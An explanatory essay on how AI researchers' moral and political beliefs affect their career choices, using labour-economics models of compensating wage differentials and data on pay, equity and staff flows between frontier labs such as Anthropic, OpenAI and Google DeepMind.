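# How AI Researchers' Career Choices Shape the Direction of AI Development

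## The people, the labs and the kinds of career decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test AI systems. Like other skilled workers, they change jobs for money, interesting problems and better equipment. Some also choose, refuse or leave an employer because of what they believe AI will do to the world, and employers sometimes hire or dismiss people over such beliefs. If enough of these decisions favor the same direction, or if a few very influential people make them, they could change which AI systems exist, how soon they arrive and what rules govern them. How often this happens is disputed, since the leading companies also answer to investors, customers and governments.

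A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini). Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, compete with them.

### What the researchers do, and why so few can do all of it

Building a large model starts with pre-training, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of data. In post-training, researchers reward the model for useful answers, working code or finished tasks. Other staff write the software that keeps the chips in use, collect data, or test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research is meant to make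 them behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do. The two overlap, and many people move between them in the course of a career. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Job titles are a poor guide to who does what. The data firm Zeki groups together research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", and counts 20,900 of them at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The count is based on public information and may be too low. Nolan adds that only a relatively small group has the experience to train and improve frontier models.

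The reason is partly that nobody can learn the work from a textbook. A training "recipe", as researchers call it, covers how large to make the model, in what proportions to mix the data, which training route to take, and which tricks keep a run from going wrong. People learn this by running expensive experiments, many of which fail. According to 华尔街见闻's article on the Chinese hiring market, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, one full experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan of computing power, or even more than a hundred million. Only a handful of firms have enough compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) to let anyone practise at that scale, and only a few people inside those firms get to direct a run. A headhunter quoted in the article said 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. Headhunters have an interest in making talent seem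 scarce, but a ByteDance recruiter gave a similar figure, citing a list of a few hundred names drawn up in 2024.

Researchers take their knowledge of how to train models with them when they change labs. In the second half of 2024 Zhou Chang, who had run pre-training for Alibaba's multimodal models (models that handle images and video as well as text), joined ByteDance, and 华尔街见闻 credits him with the quick advance that led to ByteDance's video generator, Seedance. Knowledge also spreads without anyone changing jobs, through gossip between researchers and reconstruction from public information, according to the research group Epoch AI. It points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. An experienced researcher's rare knowledge may therefore not stay rare for long.

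### Salary, shares and vesting

Pay at a frontier lab consists mainly of a cash salary and equity (shares or rights to shares), and the equity can be worth much more than the salary. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per worker across a staff of about 4,000, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That average is consistent with the $6 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on stock awards in 2025, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and cited in Fortune (2025).

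Equity usually vests, meaning it becomes the employee's property in instalments. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker describes the standard start-up schedule as four years with a one-year "cliff". Under that schedule, someone with a $4 million grant who quits after eleven months leaves with none of it. Someone who stays a full year owns $1 million, and the rest usually vests monthly. OpenAI cut the initial wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. Without a cliff, a recruit who becomes disillusioned with the lab and leaves after three months keeps $250,000 of the same grant instead of nothing. OpenAI made the change to compete for staff, but it also reduces how much money an employee loses by leaving early on grounds of conscience.

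The value of equity depends on what the company is worth later and on when the holder can sell. Unlike shares in a private company, shares in Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, trade every day, though Walker notes that OpenAI's shares are far easier to sell than those of an ordinary start-up. A lab that is about to list on a stock exchange also offers the chance to hold shares at a private price before the public can bid for them. OpenAI is now in that position. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that observers expected it to list in 2027.

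Anthropic's listing shows how large the gain can be. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 each. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026), citing the company's filings, reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, in this case $2.91 on average. Each option was worth about $80 at the offer price. Staff also held about a billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares without any purchase. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the whole pool averages a gross $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

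That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because early hires hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. If that is right, the typical holding is much nearer to $10 million than to $44 million. The average also ignores tax and the cost of exercising the options (about $5 billion in all, too little to change it much), and outstanding awards ordinarily include some that have not vested.

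Staff were also subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing, so they could not sell all their stock on the first day. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes further releases through the following year. Lock-ups affect career decisions differently from vesting, because employees who quit forfeit unvested shares but keep vested shares that are still locked up. They still have a large stake in the company's price, and so a reason not to damage it. Once people can sell, many of them will no longer need the job, and Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, asked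 on the day of the listing whether employees would leave in large numbers. Their wealth could free them to act on their beliefs or to retire.

### What makes a choice value-based

A value-based choice is a career decision that the person would have made differently if their moral or political beliefs about AI had been different but the offer, colleagues, equipment and family circumstances had been the same.

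Several other motives, most obviously pay, can produce the same move. Another is scientific taste, a preference for certain problems or methods because they seem interesting or likely to work. People also move for status, to join particular colleagues, or to get more compute for their experiments. Most real decisions combine several of these motives. Suppose Petra trains language models at one lab and has an offer from another that she considers more careful. She values the new lab's better colleagues and greater compute at $250,000 a year, and working for a lab she approves of at another $200,000 a year. If the jobs otherwise differ only in pay, whether she moves depends on how much pay she would lose.

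| Pay cut | Balance with her beliefs | Balance without them | Decision | Value-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | +$250,000 | +$50,000 | moves | no |
| $300,000 | +$150,000 | −$50,000 | moves | yes |
| $600,000 | −$150,000 | −$350,000 | stays | no |

Petra's convictions are equally sincere in all three rows, but they decide whether she moves only in the middle one, where her other reasons fall a little short. With a pay cut of $200,000, she might write a heartfelt farewell message about safety, but she would have moved even without those convictions. If the question is what difference beliefs make to where people work, hers made none in that case, though saying so may seem ungenerous.

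Nobody can observe what a researcher would have done in different circumstances. Researchers who leave a lab may cite principle because it sounds better than money, or keep quiet about principle to avoid alarming their next employer. A sacrifice is better evidence than a statement. Someone who takes the lower of two offers or gives up unvested shares has shown that pay was not decisive, though the reason may still be taste or colleagues rather than principle.

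Departures from Google DeepMind show how hard it can be to tell whether a career choice is value-based. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had brought in stricter review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them. Nolan links a run of departures to this change, along with rivals' pay, low morale and pre-IPO stock elsewhere. A researcher who left over the publication limits made a value-based choice if the objection was that secrecy in science is wrong, but not if it was that unpublished work earns no reputation. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google", which sounds more like a matter of scientific taste than of morality, though it could be both.

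### The decisions and the beliefs behind them

Seven kinds of decision can pass or fail the test:

- A researcher accepts an offer.
- A researcher declines one, or never applies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, gives a civic reason for this: as labs draw professors and students out of universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.
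- A researcher switches labs, as John Jumper did in June 2026 when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, two years after his share of a Nobel Prize.
- A researcher resigns, with or without another job to go to.
- An employer dismisses a researcher.
- An employer turns an applicant away.
- A researcher founds a new organisation. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence.

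Dismissals and rejections belong on the list even though the employer makes the decision. The same test applies to them, which is whether the employer would have kept or hired the person if that person's beliefs about AI had been different. Jumper's and Silver's moves are included only as examples of switching and founding, not as evidence that either man acted on moral or political grounds.

The beliefs that shape researchers' career choices are too varied to sort into two camps, much like the competing voices and ideologies that McQue (2026) describes in *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Fear of catastrophe, the best known of these beliefs, leads researchers to different choices. Some refuse to work at any frontier lab, while others join one to do safety research, or because a careful company in the lead seems better to them than a careless one. Some people avoid employers with defence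 contracts because they object to military work, but others seek them out because they believe their own country must have the best tools. Researchers committed to open science favour employers that publish their methods or release their models for anyone to download.

National loyalty can decide which country's labs a person will consider. That choice has high stakes if the contest between American and Chinese models is essentially a contest for talent, as Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes it. Finally, some researchers want AI to arrive sooner. They may think that delaying AI also delays medicines that would save lives, or that safety rules mostly protect the companies already in front. Leaving a lab because its reviews are too slow is as much a value-based choice as leaving because they are too quick.

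### From a belief to a product

For beliefs to shape AI through careers, a chain of events has to hold:

belief → career decision → change in a lab's staff or incentives → change in what the lab builds

Each link between a researcher's beliefs and a change at the lab can fail. A mortgage, a visa or unvested shares may keep the researcher from acting on a belief. Even if the researcher does act, the lab may change little because the next candidate does nearly the same work. But incentives can also lead a lab to respond before anyone leaves. If managers expect resignations over a contract, they may drop the contract or raise pay.

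A change in staff may also fail to change the product, and there is evidence on both sides. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which engineers who moved between firms took know-how with them and altered the firms' technological direction. Those studies concern inventors and engineers in general, so applying them to frontier labs is an inference, though a reasonable one. But researchers seldom have the final say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Other employees receive a special class of share that votes only on "certain limited matters".

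Failures compound across the three arrows. If, purely for illustration, each arrow holds half the time when the ones before it have held, one belief in eight reaches the product. The effect can also be the opposite of what was intended. Someone who leaves a lab because it is moving too fast, and takes the recipe to a slower rival, may speed up the rival without slowing the first lab.

### Exit and voice

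The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for such situations in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or try to repair it by complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his account, is an attachment that discourages people from leaving and so gives voice more time to work.

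For AI researchers, exit means leaving an organisation or refusing to join it. Voice means trying to change an organisation from inside by argument, petition or protest. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported a case of voice at OpenAI and Anthropic, where elite researchers led the push for change. Hirschman's framework fits AI labs loosely in one respect, because colleagues at a frontier lab may disagree about whether the lab is getting worse, whereas customers of a failing railway agree that late trains are bad. A faster release schedule can make people who see it as decline want to leave and people who see it as progress keener to stay.

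Exit and voice also affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could easily leave, as experienced AI researchers often can because they are scarce. But people who leave can no longer take part in internal debates, and if the most dissatisfied leave first, those who remain have less reason to object.

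## How much pay people give up to work for an employer they approve of

Petra, who was weighing two job offers, valued working for a lab she approved of at $200,000 a year. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that feelings like hers affect wages. He attributed opera singers' huge fees partly to the disrepute of singing for money, and he expected the fees to fall if the public came to disapprove less, because more people would then take up the trade.

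The modern name for such a pay difference is a compensating differential, or equalizing difference. It can be extra pay that makes up for a job's drawbacks, or lower pay that people accept in return for its attractions. Rosen (1986), in *The theory of equalizing differences*, gave the standard account. Applied to an employer's purpose, the rule for one person is short. A researcher chooses employer A over employer B if

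v + n > b − a

where

- *a* is the yearly pay at A and *b* is the yearly pay at B;
- *v* is the money value the researcher puts on A's purpose compared with B's;
- *n* is the money value of everything else that differs between the jobs, such as colleagues, hours and equipment.

If the jobs differ only in pay and purpose, *n* is zero, and the researcher chooses A when the value of its purpose, *v*, is greater than the pay gap. When *v* is positive, it is the researcher's values discount, the most pay they would give up for A's purpose. When they disapprove of A, *v* is negative, and its size is the extra pay A has to offer them. For Petra, *v* is $200,000 and *n* is $250,000, so she accepts any pay cut below $450,000.

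Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) examines effort in organisations such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits, whose staff often share the organisation's mission. People who want the mission to succeed have a reason to work hard besides the bonus, so their employer can offer a smaller one. If it takes a reward of $50,000 to get an engineer to put full effort into a project, and a successful project gives her satisfaction worth $30,000, the employer needs to offer a bonus of only $20,000. The saving depends on the match between them, so an engineer who believes in open science would need a smaller bonus at a lab that publishes its methods than at one that does not. Besley and Ghatak also pointed out that a well-matched staff can become conservative and resist innovation.

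### Why the marginal researcher sets the price

The pay premium at an unpopular lab depends on how much the marginal researcher dislikes the lab, rather than on the average dislike among researchers. The marginal researcher is the last person the lab must persuade to fill its posts.

Suppose 150 people are qualified for 100 posts at a lab that some of them dislike. Those who don't object to the lab would work there at the normal salary. If 40 people object, the other 110 can fill every post and the lab pays nothing extra, however strongly the 40 feel. If 80 object, the lab can fill only 70 posts at the normal salary and must pay more to recruit 30 of the objectors. If the premiums the 80 require are spread evenly from 0 to 100% of salary, and the lab first recruits those who require the least, the thirtieth will require a premium of about 30/80, or 37.5%, of salary.

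| People who object | Objectors the lab must win over | Premium the last of them needs | Average premium required, across all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 13% |
| 60 | 10 | 17% | 20% |
| 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 27% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 33% |

The average rises steadily with the number of objectors, while the price stays at zero until more than 50 people object and then climbs quickly. Very strong objections affect the price no more than fairly strong ones. With 80 objectors, a researcher who would refuse any sum has the same effect on salaries as one who would come for 40% extra, since the lab hires neither. Very mild objections also have little effect, because the lab can overcome them with a small premium. The price rises when people who would have come for less than the current premium start to want more. If ten of the 70 researchers with no objection came to want 60% extra, the lab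 would have to hire 40 of the original objectors, and the price would rise from 37.5% to 50%.

The cost to the lab depends on whether it can pay people different salaries. If everyone gets the same salary, a 37.5% premium for 100 people costs as much as 37.5 extra salaries, and most of that money goes to people who never objected. If the lab can negotiate privately and give each of the 30 objectors only the premium they need, the total is about 5.6 salaries. The lab fills all 100 posts either way, so the example shows only how objections affect pay, not whether refusals reduce the amount of work done.

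The lab in this example can avoid paying extra because it has 50 spare candidates. There may be few to spare for the most specialised jobs, such as leading a large pre-training run. If only 105 people were qualified for 100 posts, six objectors would be enough to make the lab pay extra.

The argument closely follows Gary Becker's in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In Becker's model, some employers dislike hiring members of a minority and will do so only at a lower wage. If there are enough unprejudiced employers to hire everyone in the minority, its members need not earn less, even though the average employer is prejudiced. If there are too few, some members must work for prejudiced employers, starting with the least prejudiced, and the wage gap depends on how prejudiced the last employer needed is. In *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, Rosen treated discrimination as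 an application of equalizing differences. With an unpopular lab the roles are reversed, since workers dislike the employer and it has to pay them more.

Lang and Majumdar summarise Rosen's result as an implicit market for each characteristic of a job, with a price that adjusts until supply meets demand. A wage gap between approved and disliked employers is that kind of price, so wage statistics can show no gap even when dozens of people would refuse to work for the disliked employer at any salary.

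### The discount in wage records

The formula's weakness is that it fits any decision if *v* can be chosen freely. Frank, in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), called this the "crank-case oil" problem, a phrase he thought the economist George Stigler might have used. If a man drinks the used oil from his car and dies in agony, an economist can always say that he must really have liked crankcase oil. To avoid this problem, one needs a pattern in pay across many people.

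Benedict and McClough (2006) examined whether business economists accept lower pay for morally satisfying work. They combined a 1998 salary survey by the economists' professional association with college students' rankings of how morally satisfying different sectors were. Pay was lower in the sectors ranked most satisfying than in those ranked low or in the middle. After correcting for who chooses which sector, they found that economists in for-profit jobs earned almost 150% more than those in nonprofits. If moral preferences explained the whole gap, the nonprofit economists would have been giving up about 60% of what they could earn, which is hard to believe. The gap may also reflect differences in the work and the fact that nonprofits tend to have less money.

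Comparisons between different people have a deeper flaw, because talented people can often get both high pay and agreeable work. Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012), quoting the academic literature, explains that workers who can earn more use some of that ability to get better conditions, so the worst jobs often pay badly as well. If abler people also choose employers they approve of, a simple comparison of salaries will understate how much pay they give up, and may even make it look as if they gain pay.

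Scott Stern avoided this problem in 2004 by comparing job offers made to the same person. He studied postdoctoral biologists and looked at how far each job let them take part in science, for instance by publishing. Offers that allowed more science paid less. This pattern depended on comparing offers to the same scientist, as one would expect if the ablest biologists get better offers in every respect.

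Even so, not every biologist would accept lower pay to do science. Sauermann and Roach, in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, surveyed 1,400 life scientists who were about to enter the job market, and found large differences in how much pay they would give up to be able to publish at a firm. A company that keeps its research secret can therefore recruit the scientists who care least about publishing. Scientists also want to publish only partly out of principle.

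By far the largest study, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), uses official records of Sweden's whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. Three hundred people rated 95 industries online for environmental sustainability, and the study compares pay in the top fifth of industries with pay in the rest. Its main estimates cover men, whose military enlistment tests provide scores for reasoning and personality. They compare men with similar scores in the same occupation, year and type of local labour market.

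Workers in the greenest industries earned about 8.4% less. In occupations that exist almost everywhere, such as accountancy, the gap was 12.7%. For IT specialists, the closest of these occupations to AI engineering, it was about 9.8%.

The pay gap between greener and less green industries was about 5% for people who moved between them and 9.7% for people who stayed in one kind. Krueger and colleagues suggest that those who stayed have stronger environmental preferences, but add that other lasting differences between the groups could explain the result. If they are right about preferences, the people who moved are probably closer to indifferent, and the 5% gap may be a better guide to how much pay it takes to change someone's choice of industry.

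Krueger and colleagues tested several other ways in which green industries might be nicer places to work, and found little evidence that these explained the lower pay. Full-time staff in the greener industries were less likely than others to work short weeks. Their pay did not catch up later in their careers, and the gap was between 7.3% and 9.5% at every age checked from 30 to 55. The gap also remained after the researchers controlled for job security, health and safety, although one set of controls reduced it to 6.4%.

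AI researchers usually choose between labs in the same industry, so the most relevant figures are those comparing rival firms, which are smaller. Employees of the firm with the best environmental rating in its industry earned 4.1% less than their industry peers. When Krueger and colleagues followed the same workers over time, the difference fell to 1.6%. It may be larger for AI researchers, because they hear a good deal about how rival labs behave, whereas few workers look up a firm's environmental rating. Swedish employees earned about 1.5% more in years when bad news about their employer's conduct came out. This is consistent with a worse reputation making staff more expensive, but some of the money may have been for extra work or to stop people leaving during the trouble.

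### Experiments on what people will accept

To find out whether approving of an employer causes people to accept less pay, researchers have to vary what workers know about the employer while keeping the job the same, because wage records cannot establish the cause. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) did this on two websites for freelance work.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for small sums, she hired Americans for a short survey and told some of them about the company's gifts to charity. She then asked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for a one-minute task. A random draw set the payment, and only people who had agreed to that amount could do the task, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum. Among the 434 workers she analysed, the average minimum was 15.8 cents for those who weren't told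 about the gifts and 14.0 cents for those who were. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

The results were clearer for the best workers, those with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they wanted about seven cents more than the others, and with it they gave up about six of those cents. On the second site, Elance, where a typical job was worth hundreds of dollars, applicants who learned of the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less on average.

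Answers to Burbano's follow-up questions suggest that the workers on Mechanical Turk took the company's generosity to charities as a sign that it would treat them fairly too. Even a selfish person would accept lower pay in return for fair treatment. Similarly, an AI researcher might accept less from a lab with a reputation for caution simply because she expects it to keep its promises to employees, in which case her choice would not be value-based.

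Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 job seekers replied, and each received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the versions included four more sentences explaining that the firm worked at cost for charitable clients. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 increased applications by about 32%, and adding the four sentences increased them by 24%. If applications rise in proportion to pay, the sentences had the same effect as a raise of roughly $3 an hour. But applying for a job takes little effort, and the study did not measure how large a pay cut the applicants would have accepted.

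The charitable message also attracted faster and more accurate workers, which Hedblom and colleagues estimated lowered the cost of each unit of work by roughly 25%. But in a larger experiment with more than 3,000 workers, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) found that 20% more employees shirked when the firm introduced a social-responsibility programme. List and Momeni attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere.

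All these experiments involved brief jobs at modest pay, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a research career. But the experiments show that information about an employer's purpose can change how much pay people ask for and where they apply, even when the work is the same.

### Uneven preferences

Since the price depends on the marginal researcher, the spread of opinion matters as much as its average. Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023), in *Polarizing Corporations*, measured that spread in Brazil with the country's largest job platform. Job seekers rated invented job adverts on a seven-point scale and in return received real adverts that matched their ratings, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. On average, they preferred firms with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices, but groups differed a great deal, with the strongest preferences among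 the highly educated, white people and political liberals.

Other benefits divided people much less. *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, by Colonnelli and colleagues, reports that women had a stronger preference for working from home, and that tastes for the remaining benefits hardly varied between groups. An employer can therefore please nearly everyone to some degree by offering flexible hours. A controversial policy may put off many candidates but leave others indifferent or pleased, so the extra pay an employer must offer depends on how many of those others are qualified. AI researchers are highly educated, so if they follow the Brazilian pattern, more of them than usual should care about an employer's conduct. But they disagree about what good conduct is, and a defence contract drives some of them away and attracts others.

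The Brazilian study gives no simple figure for how much pay a job seeker would give up. The 4% in Chicago Booth's *Skilled Workers Prefer Environmentally Conscious Companies* is an estimate of how much ESG practices widen pay differences between people who do the same job.

### Do people do what they say?

Surveys may overstate workers' willingness to give up pay. NZ Herald describes a 2021 survey in nine countries by IBM's research institute, in which nearly half of workers said they would take a lower salary to work for an environmentally and socially responsible organisation. Respondents did not have to give up any pay to say this, and someone who would give up 1% counts the same as someone who would give up 30%. Burbano points to earlier research in which people's answers to hypothetical questions did not always match their real choices, especially where generosity was involved.

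The Swedish figures fit the survey in one respect. The greenest industries had about 32% of the workforce, which is less than half, so they could have filled all their jobs with people willing to take a pay cut. A wage gap should appear in that situation, and it does. The comparison is loose, since the survey covered other countries and a wider idea of responsibility. It supports the claim that many people will give up some pay, but gives little indication of how much. The Swedish wage gaps of roughly 5 to 10% are better evidence of the amount than any survey answer, because they come from people who actually worked for less.

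### People who are already rich

Many staff at frontier labs now have enough money to ignore a pay cut. Economists have usually expected such people to give up more pay for work they believe in, because an extra dollar matters less to them. For example, two researchers might each be willing to give up 5% of their combined savings and future earnings to spend a few years at a lab they trust. One has no savings and expects to earn $4 million over her career, so she would give up at most $200,000. The other expects to earn the same but already owns $20 million in shares, so she would give up as much as $1.2 million, six times as much, even though their convictions are equally strong.

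Krueger and colleagues found the opposite in Sweden. The pay gap was largest, at 9.3%, among the poorest fifth of workers, and it shrank as wealth rose. It also fell from 16.3% at the fifth percentile of wages to 3.3% at the ninety-fifth. An earlier version of the paper, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2022), had suggested that highly skilled and younger workers were especially willing to accept lower pay. Both findings can be true, since skill and pay are different things, but they are in some tension because highly skilled workers usually earn more.

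These results do not settle how much pay rich AI researchers would give up to work for an employer they approve of. The link with wealth disappeared when Krueger and colleagues followed the same workers over time, and they had wealth data only for 2001 to 2007. Percentages can also mislead, because 3.3% of a very high salary may be more money than 16.3% of a low one. Most of the wealthiest fifth of Swedish workers still need their wages, and none of these studies shows how someone with $20 million trades pay against principle.

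The formula suggests that for a person who no longer needs the money, the pay gap *b − a* matters little, and the choice depends mostly on *v* and *n*. She then weighs her beliefs mainly against colleagues, interesting problems and access to compute, and may still choose the job she objects to. Wealth also makes an objector harder to win over with higher pay. In the example with 150 candidates, a premium of 37.5% was enough to win over the thirtieth objector, but it would hardly tempt her if she already had $20 million. The lab would have to offer her something other than money, or change the policy she objects to.

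## What draws AI researchers from one lab to another

Moves between labs are another way to compare how strongly values and money attract researchers. If many researchers would give up pay to work for a lab they approve of, that lab should keep its staff longer than rivals with similar salaries and gain more people from those rivals than it loses to them. Anthropic is the natural lab to examine. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards, and it has long advertised its focus on safety.

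### Who keeps staff and who loses them

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that follows careers through LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

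The retention rates are weaker evidence than they look. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was young and small. If it hired 300 people then, chance alone could easily produce a two-point lead over DeepMind. Meta's figure covers the whole company, most of which doesn't work on frontier models, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI lab separately. DeepMind's rate may partly reflect noncompete clauses rather than loyalty. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that DeepMind was enforcing clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers, who drew their normal salary while they waited to join a rival. They may still appear on LinkedIn as DeepMind employees during that time.

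The most recent figures on moves between labs are those Zeki gave Nolan in August 2026, which cover the 20,900 research staff mentioned earlier. SignalFire (2026) has no new ones. DeepMind hired about 12 research staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the last 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, which isn't known for caution, attracted almost as many of them as Anthropic.

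SignalFire has also calculated hires per departure, and OODA Loop quoted the figures in 2025. The first two columns below are SignalFire's and the last two are Zeki's.

| Company | Two-year retention | Engineers hired per departure, 2025 | Research staff hired per departure | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
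| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) | not given |

Both firms rank Anthropic first, but one reports 2.68 hires per departure and the other, Zeki, reports 22. They count somewhat different jobs over different months, which hardly seems enough to explain an eightfold gap. Zeki's figure fits the rest of the table better. A lab that grows by 152% a year and hires 2.68 people per departure must lose the equivalent of 90% of its starting staff each year, which is incompatible with 80% of recruits staying for two years. With 22 hires per departure, it loses about 7%.

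Headlines about these data can also mislead by confusing a group's share with its size. Zeki found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, and described this as a net loss. But if DeepMind hired about two people for every one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number rose even though their share of the staff may have fallen.

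### A lopsided flow without any values

A small, fast-growing lab will hire more people from a large lab than it loses to it, even if every researcher considers the two equally good. Suppose a large lab has 4,000 researchers and grows by 10% a year, while a small one has 400 and grows by 150%. Each year, 10% of the staff at each lab leave for reasons unrelated to their employer and choose at random among 8,000 vacancies across the industry. To replace leavers and grow, the large lab fills 800 of those vacancies in the first year and the small lab fills 640. On average, 32 researchers would then move from the large lab to the small one that year, and 4 in the other direction.

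| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 4,000 | 400 |
| Leavers in the year | 400 | 40 |
| Posts to fill (growth plus replacements) | 800 | 640 |
| Share of all vacancies | 10% | 8% |
| Leavers who go to the other lab | 32 | 4 |

Eight people move to the small lab for every one who moves to the large lab, the same as SignalFire's ratio for OpenAI and Anthropic, though nobody in the example prefers either employer. The imbalance is due entirely to growth. If neither lab grew, the large one would have 400 posts to fill and the small one 40, and equal numbers would move in each direction.

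The example also gives a rule for real labs. If researchers have no preference between two labs, the ratio of the flows between them equals the small lab's hires per departure divided by the large lab's, which is 16 ÷ 2 = 8 in the example. With Zeki's figures for 2025, the expected ratio between Anthropic and OpenAI is 22 ÷ 5.7, or about 3.9. Growth would then explain a good part of the 8 to 1 flow, but Anthropic's advantage is still about twice what growth alone predicts. SignalFire's hiring figures give an expected ratio of only 1.2, which would leave nearly all of the advantage unexplained, but those figures don't fit Anthropic's retention. For DeepMind, the expected ratio is 11 with its 2026 hiring rate and below 2 with its 2023 rate. SignalFire's flow data come from between those years, so it's unclear how much of that imbalance is due to growth.

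The phrase "8 times more likely" is also ambiguous, because SignalFire doesn't explain whether it compared numbers of people or each person's chance of moving. In the example, 0.8% of the large lab's researchers move to the small one and 1% of the small lab's researchers move to the large one, so a comparison of individual chances would slightly favour the large lab. If SignalFire compared individual chances, growth explains much less of its ratios and Anthropic's attraction is very strong. It probably compared numbers of people, since it remarked that some of the imbalance was to be expected between a "hot new startup" and a larger, older team.

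Growth inflates hires per departure too. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had each lost 10% of their starting staff every year, Zeki's growth rates would have given them about 16, 11 and 4 hires per departure. Zeki ranks the labs in that same order, so differences in growth could produce the ranking even if staff were equally loyal. The actual spread is wider, at 22 against 2, so the labs probably do differ in how well they keep people, but by less than those figures suggest. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) similarly said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's short histories and small staffs made their retention hard to judge.

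### Shares, momentum, colleagues and compute

Any movement between labs that growth doesn't explain is a measure of how attractive a lab is, and values are only one possible source of that attraction. Hayden Field, a reporter interviewed in The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, argued that ideology and mission now motivate AI workers more than pay does, because few of them badly need more money. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that top researchers weigh financial rewards, access to compute, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly and in line with the researcher's own beliefs.

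The most obvious alternative explanation to values is the chance to own shares before a company goes public. Anthropic and OpenAI could both offer this in the summer of 2026, while Google and Meta had been public for years, which may explain some of the departures from DeepMind. If pre-listing shares were the main attraction, Anthropic should start to lose its recruiting advantage over OpenAI, now that it has listed and OpenAI has not. This won't be a clean test, because the listing has also made many of Anthropic's existing staff rich enough to leave.

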